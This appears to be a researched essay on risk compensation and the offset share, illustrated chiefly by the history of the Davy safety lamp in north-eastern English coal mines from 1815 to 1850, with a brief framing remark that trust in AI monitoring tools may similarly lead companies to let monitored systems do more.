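# Safety devices and riskier operation in mining, shipping and driving, and the bearing on AI oversight

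## How a safety device can lead to more dangerous operation

Offsetting behaviour is riskier conduct that people adopt because a safety measure has made that conduct less dangerous. It is also called risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of new car safety rules. For example, nineteenth-century British mine owners used the safety lamp to work seams full of firedamp, the flammable gas, mainly methane, that coal releases. Ships' masters who had radar kept up their speed in fog, and some drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. Companies that build AI systems may now face a similar problem, since a company that trusts its monitoring tools may let the system it monitors do more.

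The idea predates Peltzman. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and leaves the same relative margin as before. A decade later Smeed agreed that there would nearly always be some tendency of this sort, but saw no reason why it should always cancel the benefit exactly. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Science Serving Society, 1991), a chapter from the traffic researcher Leonard Evans's book *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, opens with both remarks. Much of the later dispute has been about Smeed's point, the size of the response, rather than whether it exists.

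### Why a safer activity is worth doing more of

Someone who runs a dangerous activity usually chooses how far to push it, such as how fast to drive a car or ship, how deep to dig a mine, or how many men to send into it. Pushing further brings a benefit but also adds expected harm, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by its severity. It makes sense to keep going until the benefit of the next step no longer exceeds the harm it adds. A safety device reduces the harm added by each step, so some steps that were not worth taking before become worthwhile.

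Suppose a driver can travel at 40, 50 or 60 miles an hour, and we can price both time and danger in dollars per trip. Expected harm at 40 is $4. Going at 50 instead saves time worth $5 and adds $3 of expected harm. Going at 60 instead of 50 saves another $3 worth of time but adds $5 of harm, so the driver picks 50, with expected harm of $7. Now better brakes halve the harm at every speed. If the driver stays at 50, expected harm falls to $3.50. But the step to 60 now adds only $2.50 of harm and still saves $3 worth of time, so the driver speeds up to 60, where expected harm is $6, only a seventh less than before the new brakes.

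If the extra time had been worth $2, the driver would have stayed at 50 and kept the whole gain in safety. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly the benefits of going faster diminish. In *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, Hause (2006) builds a model in which a single measure of diminishing returns determines the size of the offset, and derives the conditions under which the response outweighs the direct gain and harm increases.

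Peltzman described the driver's choice in terms of "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and whatever else a driver can get only by giving up some safety. A textbook treatment, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, models this choice with simple algebra. Driving intensity equals the quality of the car's safety features, *S*, multiplied by the accident risk *r* that the driver accepts. The driver's satisfaction equals intensity multiplied by (1 − *r*), or *S* × *r* × (1 − *r*), which is largest when *r* is one half, whatever the value of *S*. The risks are unrealistically high to keep the graph readable. If *S* doubles, an engineer who assumes that driving intensity won't change predicts that risk will fall from 50% to 25%. The driver in the model doubles intensity instead, so risk stays at 50%.

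That perfect cancellation comes from the formula chosen for the driver's tastes, so it would be a mistake to read much into it. With other tastes, the driver would keep part of the gain, and LibreTexts acknowledges that only data can show how much.

Drivers may not actually think this way. The Science Serving Society chapter ridicules the idea that people who amble to their cars after work then begin trading seconds against a risk of death, or that a drunk driver speeds at night to get home three minutes sooner. That seems right about what drivers think, but the same chapter reports behaviour in the direction the model predicts. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, though not fast enough to use up all the extra grip. In a test on private roads, Evans and Herman put people in a stationary car, with its acceleration set to normal or restricted, and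 asked for the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Normal acceleration gave 0.50 seconds more margin, and drivers used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps. Perhaps people respond to how a car feels, and the economist's arithmetic roughly summarises the result.

### Three routes from a device to more danger

The driver in these examples takes less care on each trip because the car makes mistakes less dangerous. This is what most people mean by risk compensation, and it is the mechanism that traffic researchers have studied most.

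A mine owner can undo a safety gain without anyone becoming careless. If a lamp makes it possible to work a seam previously judged too gassy, the owner may open it, and the miners who go in may be as cautious as they were in the old workings. But exposure, the amount of the risky activity, has grown. It can be measured in tons dug, miners employed, days of fog sailed or miles driven. In *Accident Models: Risk Homeostasis* (2011), the psychologist Gerald Wilde imagines a cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette smoked. Smokers smoke twice as many, so each of them is in as much danger as before, but fewer people give up and more people start, so total deaths from smoking rise. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, reports Orr's suggestion that safer cars could lead people to drive more in bad weather,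 and parents to let their teenagers drive.

People can also neglect an older protection once they trust a new device. A complementary safeguard is a second protection, such as ventilation in a mine or slow speed in fog, that protects against dangers the device does not cover and against the device's failure. A mine owner who relies on safety lamps may spend less on ventilation. This loss is easy to miss because the device still works as its makers promised.

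Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, distinguish safety devices that replace care from those that make care more worthwhile. Rumble strips at the edge of a road wake a drowsy driver, which makes it less important to stop and rest. Better brakes might have the opposite effect, because an alert driver who spots a hazard can now stop in time, which makes staying alert more worthwhile. If drivers respond by paying more attention, the brakes improve safety more than the engineers expected. Evidence is needed on whether real drivers do this, and the tyre and acceleration results above suggest they may not.

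### The offset share

To compare cases as different as lamps and brakes we need a common measure. The engineering effect of a device is the fall in harm it would bring if everyone went on behaving exactly as before. The offset share is the part of that fall which failed to appear:

offset share = 1 − (observed fall in harm ÷ engineering effect)

Suppose engineers expect a device to prevent 200 of 1,000 deaths a year, a 20% cut, but it prevents only 120, a 12% cut. The device achieved 12/20, or 60%, of the expected gain. People's responses cancelled the other 40%, so the offset share is 0.4. The Science Serving Society chapter uses the same measure with the sign reversed. There, the actual change is the engineering effect multiplied by (1 + *f*), so a 40% offset is an *f* of −0.4.

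A share of 0 means no offset, a share of 1 means that nothing was gained, and a share above 1 means that harm rose. Painted pedestrian crossings may be an example of a share above 1. Herms compared 400 marked crossings with 400 unmarked ones over five years, in which drivers hit 177 pedestrians in the marked crossings and 31 in the unmarked ones. After allowing for the heavier use of marked crossings, a pedestrian was about twice as likely to be hit in one. The Science Serving Society chapter attributes this to pedestrians feeling safer than the drivers' conduct justified. The share can also be negative, when people become more careful. For laws that make drivers wear seat belts, the chapter's estimate of *f* corresponds to an offset share between −0.2 and 0.1, and its guess is that buckling up reminds people that crashes happen.

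The offset share is only as accurate as the figure used for the engineering effect, which is always an estimate because nobody observed it. If the device in the example could have cut deaths by only 15%, the same 12% fall gives an offset share of 0.2, half the earlier figure. Overestimating the engineering effect therefore raises the offset share just as riskier driving would, and so does anything else that pushed deaths up at the same time. A large offset share is a reason to look for riskier behaviour, but it does not by itself show that there was any.

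### Deaths per year, per worker and per ton

Whether a safety device reduces harm can also depend on what harm is measured against. Suppose 1,000 miners dig 200,000 tons of coal in a year and 10 of them die. A new lamp should halve the deaths if nothing else changes, but the owner opens richer, gassier seams and hires 500 more miners. They now dig 450,000 tons a year, and 18 die. Deaths per ton have fallen by 20%, but deaths per miner have risen by 20%.

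| Measure of harm | Before | After | Change | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 10 | 18 | up 80% | 2.6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 10 | 12 | up 20% | 1.4 |
| Deaths per 100,000 tons | 5 | 4 | down 20% | 0.6 |

The owner can truthfully report that coal has become safer to produce, even though each miner runs a greater risk than before and nearly twice as many people die. The middle row is the relevant one for a miner deciding whether to go down the pit, while the bottom row shows how many people die for a given amount of coal. Only total deaths reflect the effect of newly opened operations, but they can overstate the effect of the lamps, since a mine may grow for unrelated reasons, such as a higher price for coal.

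Real traffic statistics show a milder form of the same divergence. LibreTexts gives the American traffic death rate as 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.17 in 2017, a fall of about a third. But Americans drove many more miles in 2017, so the number of deaths fell by much less.

### Wilde's theory of a fixed target

Unlike the arguments so far, Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis implies that people will offset a safety gain completely, at least in the long run. He holds that people have a target level of risk, the amount they will accept in exchange for the activity's benefits. When the risk they perceive differs from this target, they adjust their behaviour until the two match. Wilde compares this to a thermostat. Opening a window changes a house's temperature for a while, but the heating responds, and the average changes only if someone resets the dial. Likewise, a safety device that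 doesn't change the target can change the accident rate only until people notice the change and adjust.

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of how near people stood to each other during the Covid-19 pandemic, distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis, which are easily confused. Risk compensation is a pattern of behaviour in which one protective act leads to another that is less safe. Homeostasis is a supposed mental mechanism that would explain this pattern, so one can observe the behaviour and still reject the mechanism. People did stand closer in masked encounters, but the compensation was at best partial.

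Wilde's favourite example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Serious accidents dropped sharply and then returned to their old level, over about a year according to Vrolix. Wilde's explanation is that drivers at first overestimated the danger and later corrected their estimate. This is probably true, but it does little to support the idea that drivers have a fixed target level of risk. Once Swedes were used to the new side, the roads were about as dangerous as before the switch. Drivers with no target, who take more care when things look frightening, would have produced the same fall and rise in accidents.

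The main objection to the theory is that it can be made to fit any result. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, attributes this objection to the traffic researcher Rune Elvik. If accidents stay the same, the theory explains this by a constant target level of risk, and if they fall, it explains this by a change in the target. Nobody can check these explanations because Wilde gives no independent way to measure the target. The theory does badly when critics hold it to a definite prediction. The Science Serving Society chapter points out that deaths per mile on some American rural roads were more than nine times those on urban interstates, and that the rate for the whole country was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde can reply that his claim concerns accidents per hour or per head of population, not per mile, but no plausible conversion from miles to hours removes differences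 of that size. The claim about deaths per head has not held up either, since the American figure fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012.

Wilde's practical advice is better than his theory, and does not depend on it. If motives matter, then paying people to avoid accidents should work, and in a companion article, *Safety Incentive Programmes*, Wilde describes a German scheme that gave truck and van drivers 350 marks for each half-year without an accident that was their fault. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third in the first year and stayed there for over three decades. (Schemes like this do tempt people to hide minor accidents.)

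### When people respond and when they do not

If the response is sometimes large and sometimes nil, it helps to know in advance which to expect. James Hedlund surveyed the field in a lecture that the journal *Injury Prevention* printed in 2000, and described risk compensation as our tendency to "use up" the additional safety. He proposed four conditions for it. Vrolix presents them as rules of thumb, under which people are unlikely to offset a safety measure if any condition is missing.

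For a safety measure to change how people behave, they have to notice it. Steel beams inside car doors protect people who mostly do not know that the beams are there, and the Science Serving Society chapter found no case in which a change invisible to road users had produced a measurable response. The measure also has to affect people, by making the task physically easier or by making them feel safer. They need a motive to change what they do, such as time, money or excitement, and the freedom to change it. Drivers have a good deal of freedom because the police enforce most traffic laws only loosely, while a closely supervised operator has much less. A mine owner with a new lamp would seem to meet all four conditions, because the owner knows about the lamp, can now send miners where there is gas, profits from the coal and, unless there is an inspector, decides alone.

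An OECD expert group reached similar criteria in 1990 and put more stress on feedback. Pfafferott reports in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* that the group thought adaptation particularly likely where drivers directly feel what the measure does. Drivers feel the effect of brakes at the first red light, whereas an airbag does nothing until a crash.

Theory and observation disagree about which safety devices make people less careful. In Hoy and Polborn's model, a device that makes accidents less severe always reduces care, since an accident would do less harm, while a device that makes accidents less frequent can either increase or reduce care. Observers of real traffic report nearly the reverse. Elvik, whose list of factors Vrolix reproduces, expects people to adapt more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that make them less severe, and the Science Serving Society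 chapter finds little response to the second kind. The most likely reason is that real drivers, unlike those in the model, don't know their chances of dying. For most people on most trips, death in a crash is too remote to influence how they drive, and it would still be too remote if the danger were halved. A mine explosion that kills dozens of people in the next valley is less remote, so the traffic finding may not hold in other industries.

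### Who chooses the risk and who bears it

People who offset a safety device by taking more risk are sometimes just getting what they want. A 1977 essay from the Cato Institute observes that we do not always buy the safest ladder, and that we knowingly accept some danger in exchange for other benefits. The driver in the dollar example ended up both faster and slightly safer. Even in the textbook model, where the offset is complete, the driver's satisfaction doubles because the driver gets twice the intensity at the old level of risk. Someone who counts only deaths would miss that benefit and call the device useless.

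This defence holds only if people judge the danger correctly. If the usual explanation is right, the pedestrians on the painted crossings wrongly thought they were safe, so they were not knowingly trading safety for convenience.

It also needs the person who takes the extra risk to be the one who bears it. Hoy and Polborn work out what happens when each person's safety depends partly on everybody else's care. The effect of a better device on a typical person's well-being then has two parts:

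total effect = direct gain from the device + (value to me of other people's care × change in that care)

If other people's care makes no difference to me, the second part is zero, and a better device leaves everyone better off, however much less care they take. If it does make a difference, and the device leads everyone to take less care, the second part is negative. It can outweigh the first, so that even a free device makes everyone worse off. This can happen even when every driver acts sensibly, because each gains from going a little faster but suffers from the others' speed.

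*The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003) argues that safety rules increase the harm to outsiders if they reduce the loss in each accident, but lower it if they reduce the number of accidents. A seat belt protects the driver but not a cyclist the driver hits, whereas preventing the crash protects both.

Hoy and Polborn's drivers each endanger the others and are endangered by them. Risk is shared less evenly in a mine, where the owner decides which seams to open and sells the coal, but the miners are exposed to the gas. The owner takes miners' deaths into account only to the extent that they cost the owner money, through higher wages, a wrecked pit or a penalty. Where those costs are small, the owner may open a seam that no miner would have chosen to open given the danger.

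## The miners' safety lamp in Britain, 1815 to 1850

At the start of the nineteenth century the coal owners of Northumberland and Durham were digging deeper and meeting more firedamp, while most of their miners still worked by candlelight. In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. In response, local clergymen and gentlemen founded the Sunderland Society to find safer ways to light and ventilate mines, and in 1815 the society turned to the chemist Humphry Davy. Davy collected samples of firedamp in the north-east that summer, began experiments in London in October, and had a working lamp by the end of December; it passed its first underground test at Hebburn colliery on 9 January 1816 (James, 2015, *Safety Underground*).

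Miners already had a substitute for the candle in the steel mill, which dated from about 1760. Someone turned a small steel wheel against flints to make a stream of sparks. The light was feeble, and according to Boyd (1879), in *Coal Mines Inspection*, turning the wheel occupied one person and sometimes two. The mill was safer than a candle, but its sparks could still ignite some mixtures of gas and air. Galloway (1898), in *Annals of Coal Mining and the Coal Trade*, records that miners at Hebburn in 1825 went back to a steel mill while their hot Davy lamps cooled. The sparks lit the gas, and four men suffocated.

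### How wire gauze stops a flame

A flame spreads through gas by heating the gas beside it until it ignites. When a flame reaches a small enough hole in a piece of metal, the metal absorbs so much heat that the gas on the other side stays too cool to burn. Davy found that explosions would not travel through tubes narrower than about an eighth of an inch. He first built lamps with narrow glass tubes, then tried nested metal cylinders, and finally found that a cylinder of wire gauze also stopped the flame. Air passed freely through the gauze and kept the lamp alight, and any firedamp that came in with it burned inside the cylinder.

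The holes in the gauze had to be small and regular. John Buddle, the coalfield's leading "viewer" (the local word for a colliery's managing engineer), used gauze with about 784 holes per square inch and carried a pocket lens to check it.

George Stephenson, an engineer at Killingworth colliery who later became famous for his railways, developed a similar lamp in the same months by trial and error. He put the flame inside a glass and let air in through small holes at the bottom. William Clanny, a doctor near Sunderland, had described a lamp to the Royal Society in 1813, but History Today's *Davy's lamp described* calls it clumsy, and miners never took to it. Galloway, in *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain* (1882), notes that Stephenson and Clanny both later added Davy's gauze to their own designs.

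Davy's lamp also detected gas. As firedamp increased, the flame grew taller and turned blue at the edges, and then a blue flame filled the cylinder. If the air held too little oxygen, the flame went out. Miners had long watched candles for the same signs, but a candle would cause an explosion if they misjudged the gas.

The lamp still gave light when gas was burning inside the gauze, so miners could see this warning and carry on working, as many did at first. Buddle recalled his delight when he first hung a lamp in a mine and saw it glow red-hot, and Galloway reports that colliers in parts of Yorkshire worked for hours with red-hot lamps. By 1835 northern viewers thought this imprudent and usually withdrew their men when gas fired in the lamps.

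The lamp's gauze could fail in several ways, including when the air was moving. In 1822 the inventor Goldsworthy Gurney found that a flame would pass through it if the explosive mixture was moving at 300 feet a minute, about the speed of a brisk walk. Buddle's standard air current in 1813 moved at 180 feet a minute, so a miner who walked into it with an unshielded lamp could easily exceed Gurney's limit. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, describe these early lamps as designed for still air.

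Davy knew of the danger and demonstrated it at one of the Earl of Durham's collieries, where he had Buddle hold a lamp in a jet of firedamp. As Buddle moved it towards the nozzle, the gauze turned red-hot and the gas outside the lamp exploded, burning the nap off his coat. Davy told those present to shield their lamps in such currents, but some mining engineers did not hear of this precaution until 1835.

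Damage to the lamp was a simpler problem. At Wallsend in August 1818, a man whose lamp had gone out sent a boy to relight it, then shouted at him to hurry. The boy ran and fell, and the lamp struck the corner of an iron rail. The blow opened a hole just wide enough for a penknife blade, and the resulting explosion killed four people.

Miners also unscrewed the lamp's protective gauze on purpose, because the lamp gave only about a quarter as much light as a candle. In June 1817 a hewer (a man who cuts the coal) at Harraton colliery complained that he could not see, ignored his workmate's protests and took off the top. The workmate left in time, but the explosion killed 38 men and boys, and the fumes probably killed eight more in a neighbouring pit two days later. Buddle said in 1829 that someone was punished for mishandling a lamp almost every month.

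### What Buddle told the House of Lords

The miners of the north-east adopted the lamp quickly. In a statement printed in Davy's *On the Safety Lamp for Preventing Explosions in Mines*, Buddle reported that every colliery he supervised was using it extensively within ten months. When a House of Lords committee questioned him about the coal trade in 1829, he had seen the results for thirteen years.

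The Select Committee asked J. Buddle whether the lamp had much reduced accidents from explosions. *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* records his reply that he believed it had, but that taking the last 34 years together, in scarcely half of which miners had had the lamp, "the loss of life has been nearly about the same". He explained that miners were now working more dangerous pits, which they "could not have possibly worked without it", and that the risk had increased "in a very great degree". Without the lamp, he said, these pits would not have existed, since the only alternative was the steel mill. Many collieries were new, and owners had reopened old ones "producing the best coals" that would otherwise have lain idle.

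Buddle was describing greater exposure rather than less careful miners, and he had helped to bring it about himself.

He gave the Lords no figures for the deaths, and his explanation suited him because it cleared both the lamp he admired and the managers who used it of blame. Boyd, writing fifty years later, overstates his words by reporting that he said deaths had risen. But other evidence supports what he said about reopened mines. The owners of Walker colliery abandoned it in 1811, and Galloway reports that the Davy lamp allowed it to reopen in 1818. He adds that miners went back into large abandoned areas of Wallsend, Willington, Percy Main, Hebburn, Jarrow, Elswick and Benwell. *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility*, a booklet for colliers at Oldham in Lancashire that a royal commission reprinted in 1842, says that before Davy, firedamp was an almost insurmountable obstacle to many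 local pits.

Much of the recovered coal came from pillars. Miners in the north-east first drove a grid of passages through a seam, which they called working the "whole" coal, and left thick pillars to hold up the roof. Later they removed the pillars and let the roof fall behind them. Gas collected in the collapsed areas, so owners of gassy mines had often abandoned the pillars before the lamp allowed miners to extract them.

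### The Bensham seam at Wallsend

Wallsend colliery, a few miles east of Newcastle, is an example of this pattern. In 1820 its managers sank a shaft to a deeper seam, the Bensham, which was full of gas. By October 1821 the new workings extended at most a hundred yards from the shaft, and Buddle knew that gas there sometimes built up to explosive levels. Two young overmen, or underground foremen, had avoided accidents by constant watchfulness. As an extra precaution, the managers then put the colliery's most experienced overman in charge. Soon afterwards an explosion killed 52 of the 56 people in the pit. Buddle suspected that the overman had trusted his own judgment too much and had been slow to order the lights out.

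A wooden partition divided the shaft so that fresh air could go down one side and foul air come up the other. The explosion blew out the partition, the circulation stopped, and those who had survived the blast suffocated. When Buddle later extended another shaft down to the Bensham seam, he sank the lower part as two small shafts with solid rock between them. The upper part kept its wooden partition.

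On 18 June 1835 the seam exploded again and killed 102 people. About 180 feet of the partition fell and blocked both small shafts, and Buddle thought that at least half the victims might otherwise have lived. Investigators traced the explosion to two men who had been blasting rock from a tunnel roof. The managers allowed them candles for the blasting but required safety lamps a short distance away, near a pair of doors that closed off a very gassy part of the mine. The investigators concluded from where part of one man's lamp lay that he had gone up to the doors with a naked light. At the inquest Buddle called the Bensham a dangerous seam that needed the utmost care. The coroner told the jury that it was not their role to decide whether working the seam at all was wise.

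The owners of nearby Jarrow had sunk a shaft to the same seam, and explosions there killed 34 people in 1826 and 42 in 1830. Including the deaths at Wallsend, explosions in this seam killed 230 people in fourteen years. That is more than a third of the roughly 640 deaths in the explosions that Galloway lists for Northumberland and Durham between 1817 and 1835. This is the strongest evidence for Buddle's claim that new and more dangerous workings kept the death toll up.

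The hewers at Wallsend in 1835 were using candles, and so were the miners in the part of Jarrow that exploded in 1830, so it is not obvious why anyone needed Davy's lamp to open the seam. Most likely, the owners needed it as a reserve. Miners could cut the whole coal by candle while the air was good, switch to lamps when it was not, and rely on lamps to bring out the pillars later. Sinking a pit could cost over £30,000, by Buddle's figures, and an owner who expected to recover the pillars had more reason to spend it. This explanation is an inference, because Buddle never set out the calculation.

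### Three counts of the dead

Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry in the 19th Century (Classroom Activity)* reprints John Sykes's totals of mining deaths in the north-east, which he compiled from newspaper reports in 1835. The House of Commons appointed a committee on accidents in mines the same year, and Boyd gives its totals for the eighteen years before and after the lamp was introduced. *England: The Other Within*, a museum website, quotes a modern count of deaths in major accidents in Northumberland and Durham before the lamp.

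| Count | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sykes, from newspapers | 1770–1784 | 47 |
| Sykes, from newspapers | 1785–1799 | 170 |
| Sykes, from newspapers | 1800–1814 | 323 |
| Sykes, from newspapers | 1815–1829 | 587 |
| England: The Other Within, major accidents only | 1786–1815 | 558 |
| Commons committee | 18 years before the lamp | 447 |
| Commons committee | 18 years after the lamp | 538 |

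The committee admitted that its returns were defective, but its later figure is close to the total of about 525 deaths in the explosions Galloway lists for 1817 to 1834, so it was probably counting much the same accidents. Deaths rose by a fifth after the lamp arrived according to the committee's figures, and by four-fifths according to Sykes's.

James's account seems to contradict both. He reports that in the north-eastern coalfield, the number of miners killed per million tons of coal rose steeply before 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards, and then declined gradually, except in 1844.

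Part of the conflict comes from the dates. Sykes's last period begins in 1815, before any miner had a Davy lamp, so it includes 75 people who died that year when water burst into Heaton colliery. Without them, his increase is about 60%. His death totals were also rising before the lamp, more than tripling between the first and second periods and nearly doubling between the second and third.

The early figures are also too low. Boyd says that inquests on miners were not customary before 1814, and that owners stifled inquiry because they disliked or feared it. The Sunderland Society complained to the magistrates, a judge raised the matter at the Newcastle assizes in 1814, and inquests then became frequent. According to Spartacus Educational, powerful owners also often persuaded local newspapers, Sykes's only source, not to report deaths. Recording therefore improved just before the lamp arrived,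 which makes deaths seem to rise even if they did not. This would account for the committee's whole increase if its earlier total missed 17% of the deaths and its later one missed none.

Coal output also grew. Boyd and Galloway give national estimates of 10 million tons in 1800, 15 million in 1816 and 20 million in 1830, so average output was about 50% higher in the committee's second period than in its first. If output in the north-east grew at the same rate, a 20% rise in deaths means deaths per ton fell by about 20%. The fall was smaller if the north-east grew more slowly than the country as a whole, which may well have happened because other coalfields were expanding fast.

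A drop of a fifth is not steep, but the committee was comparing eighteen-year averages, whereas James's curve falls from a peak. The years just before the lamp were exceptionally bad. The disasters at Felling and Heaton alone killed 167 people between 1812 and 1815, an average of more than 40 a year, while all the explosions in Galloway's list from 1817 to 1835 killed an average of about 34 a year. Some improvement on 1812–1815 was likely with or without a new lamp, because such a run of disasters seldom lasts. The disasters had also prompted people to ask Davy for help.

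So the total number of deaths could rise, or stay level as Buddle said, while deaths per ton of coal fell. Buddle told the Lords in 1829 that the Tyne collieries employed 8,491 people underground and the Wear collieries about 9,000 above and below ground. If the same proportion worked underground on the Wear as on the Tyne, explosions were killing about two in every thousand underground workers each year. No similar count of the workforce exists from before the lamp, so it is impossible to say whether the risk to each miner was higher or lower than in 1800.

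### Whether the lamps or the candles were to blame

The Commons committee of 1835 also heard a different explanation, that the lamp itself caused explosions. Its main advocates were Upton and Roberts, two London manufacturers who had patented a rival lamp. The committee watched tests of nine lamps at London University, and explosive currents drove the flame through the gauze of every lamp except Upton and Roberts's. The committee recommended that lamp, but northern miners never used it because it went out at the slightest disturbance.

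The Davy lamp could fail, but few known disasters began that way. Buddle testified that his collieries had used 1,000 to 1,500 lamps a day for years and that he had not known "one solitary instance" of a lamp causing an explosion. He overstated this, since he had investigated the broken lamp at Wallsend in 1818 and blamed it for four deaths. Perhaps he was thinking only of undamaged lamps. Of the roughly 640 deaths in Galloway's list, only those four have a lamp as the reported cause, while about 220 resulted from candles and other naked lights, including the lamp that the hewer unscrewed at Harraton. Buddle blamed candles for another 47 deaths at Springwell in 1833.

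Galloway gives no source of ignition for most of the remaining deaths, and some of those explosions may have started at a lamp. The committee suspected that misplaced trust in lamps had caused disasters that no one survived to explain. Even so, the known cases strongly suggest that candles were the main cause.

Twenty years after Davy's invention, most miners in the north-east still used candles for most of their work. Owners had begun to blast coal loose with gunpowder instead of wedging it out, and there seemed little point in protecting gas from a miner's flame if he was then going to set off a charge. Lamps therefore went mainly to the pillar workings, where blasting was unnecessary. A committee of coal owners later pointed out that there had been eleven great explosions in the two counties in fourteen years, and that all but one doubtful case had happened where miners had not yet started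 on the pillars. The owners had an interest in the argument, but it agrees with the details of the individual explosions.

After the Jarrow explosion of 1830, Buddle wrote that without gunpowder miners could not get the coal out in a saleable state or at a profit. Nicholas Wood, the viewer at Killingworth, said the same of his own mine. Both men also claimed that candles were safer than lamps. Buddle thought a candle kept "every man upon the alert". Wood had tried combining lamps with blasting but gave it up, partly because he thought using lamps where they were not strictly necessary made miners careless.

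This is an early statement of risk compensation, made more than a century before traffic researchers took up the subject. The viewers had seen many miners at work and may have noticed a real effect. But the belief was also very convenient for managers who wanted to keep blasting, and the explosions in their candle-lit workings are evidence against it.

In much of the coalfield, the lamp "failed" to prevent explosions because the miners who set them off were using candles instead. This does not refute Buddle's account of the more dangerous mines. The lamp was rarer still in the Midlands and Lancashire, where many managers brought it out only to inspect the workings on a Monday morning.

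### Trust in lamps and neglect of air

Good ventilation complements the safety lamp. It carries firedamp away before it can build up, so it protects a mine whatever light the miners use. After an explosion at the St Hilda pit in South Shields killed about fifty people in June 1839, townspeople formed a committee that spent three years questioning pitmen, visiting mines and testing lamps. The committee accused the coal owners of neglecting ventilation.

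The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines*, a review from February 1843, quotes the committee's main conclusion that owners had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" while comparatively neglecting the "far more important and safe system of ventilation". In one colliery, a single shaft less than 14 feet across ventilated more than seventy miles of passages. In another, the air was so foul that nobody could measure its speed by the usual method of flashing gunpowder and timing the smoke, because the flash might have blown up the mine. The committee blamed the practice of saving money on shafts, not the officers or the miners, whose constant watchfulness it admired.

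Wallsend fits this criticism. When it exploded in 1835, about 5,000 cubic feet of air a minute passed through it, slightly less than the 5,400 to 7,200 that Buddle had described as his standard before the lamp existed. Much more was possible, since Penshaw, a colliery on the Wear with the same number of shafts, was drawing 49,000 cubic feet a minute up just one of them. Buddle was chief viewer to Penshaw's owner, yet he learned of this only when the man in charge there testified to the Commons committee. Buddle afterwards stopped the man in the street to ask what he meant by it.

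It is harder to show that the lamp caused the neglect. In 1813, two years before Davy began his experiments, Buddle had already written that no further improvement in mechanical ventilation would prevent explosions, and that the remedy would have to come from chemistry. Some collieries on the Wear greatly increased their ventilation even though they also had lamps. The lamp probably let owners who did not want to sink more shafts put it off for longer. A Commons committee came to a similar view in 1852, when it found that too much trust in the Davy lamp had led owners to neglect ventilation.

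Lamps were far cheaper than shafts, which helps to explain the temptation to rely on them. A Davy lamp cost five or six shillings, and sinking a pit could cost £30,000, enough to buy 100,000 lamps. A shaft meant only for ventilation would have cost less, and the South Shields committee thought that Buddle had grossly exaggerated the cost of extra shafts in his evidence to Parliament.

### Who gained and who died

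The profits from the reopened seams went first to the coal owners. Davy took none. He had refused to patent the lamp, although Buddle told him a patent might bring in £5,000 or £10,000 a year. The owners gave him silver plate worth £2,500.

An explosion could cost the owners a large investment, since Buddle told the Lords that no one would insure a colliery against fire, flood or any other accident. But they paid little for the lives lost. Miners might in principle have demanded higher wages for entering more dangerous pits, but Buddle reported that wages had fallen slightly since the Napoleonic wars (though food had become cheaper too) and that there was not enough work to go round. A man who could not get a full week's work would have found it hard to refuse a gassy seam.

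The law did not make owners pay either. When 95 men and boys died at Haswell colliery in County Durham in 1844, the families' lawyer persuaded the prime minister to send two leading scientists, Michael Faraday and Charles Lyell, to the inquest. Faraday found that he had sat down on a bag of gunpowder while a naked candle was burning. The jury still called the explosion an accident, and James explains that this verdict freed the owners from compensating the families. Faraday and Lyell recommended piping gas out of the collapsed workings, but a coal trade committee rejected the idea as impracticable and too expensive.

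Many of the dead were children. The Wallsend explosion of 1835 killed 27 men and 75 boys, and one at Sheriff Hill in 1819 killed two men and 33 boys. In both cases nearly all the hewers had gone home, while the boys stayed behind to move the coal they had cut. Most victims of these explosions died from suffocation in the fumes or the force of the blast, not from burns.

In 1849 The Spectator called the lamp "a fatal gift", in a passage that Spartacus Educational reprints. The magazine said that owners had used the lamp to mine coal in places too gassy for a naked flame, and that only a layer of gauze now kept the air miners breathed from exploding.

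### How much of the gain was lost

Nobody at the time estimated the lamp's engineering effect, and the use of candles makes it hard to estimate now. The effect may have been large in the pillar workings, but it was probably much smaller across the whole coalfield, since most of the great explosions happened where miners were not using lamps. The table below therefore tries three values for the effect. It takes the change in deaths from the Commons committee, from Buddle, and from the committee's figures adjusted for a 50% growth in output.

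| Measure of harm | Observed change | Offset share if the lamp should have prevented 25% of deaths | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year, Commons committee | up 20% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Deaths per year, Buddle | none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deaths per ton, adjusted committee figures | down 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Judged by deaths per year, riskier mining seems to have cancelled out all of the lamp's safety benefit or more, however large that benefit was. But the offset was almost certainly smaller than these figures suggest. The committee's total for the earlier period missed some deaths, which exaggerates the increase. Owners also had reasons besides the lamp to expand their mines. Coalfields that hardly used lamps were growing and becoming gassier too, as steam engines, ironworks and gasworks burned more coal, so deaths would probably have kept rising for a while without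 the lamp.

Measured by deaths per ton, riskier working offset at most part of the lamp's benefit. It may have offset hardly any if the lamp's engineering effect was near the low end of the table, as the continued use of candles suggests. Better figures for north-eastern output could change these estimates considerably in either direction, and the records don't allow an estimate for deaths per miner. A weaker version of Buddle's claim still holds. Owners did use the lamp to put people to work in places that had been too dangerous before, and the deaths there offset much, perhaps all, of the lamp's yearly saving in lives.

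## How deeper coal mines became safer, 1850 to 1900

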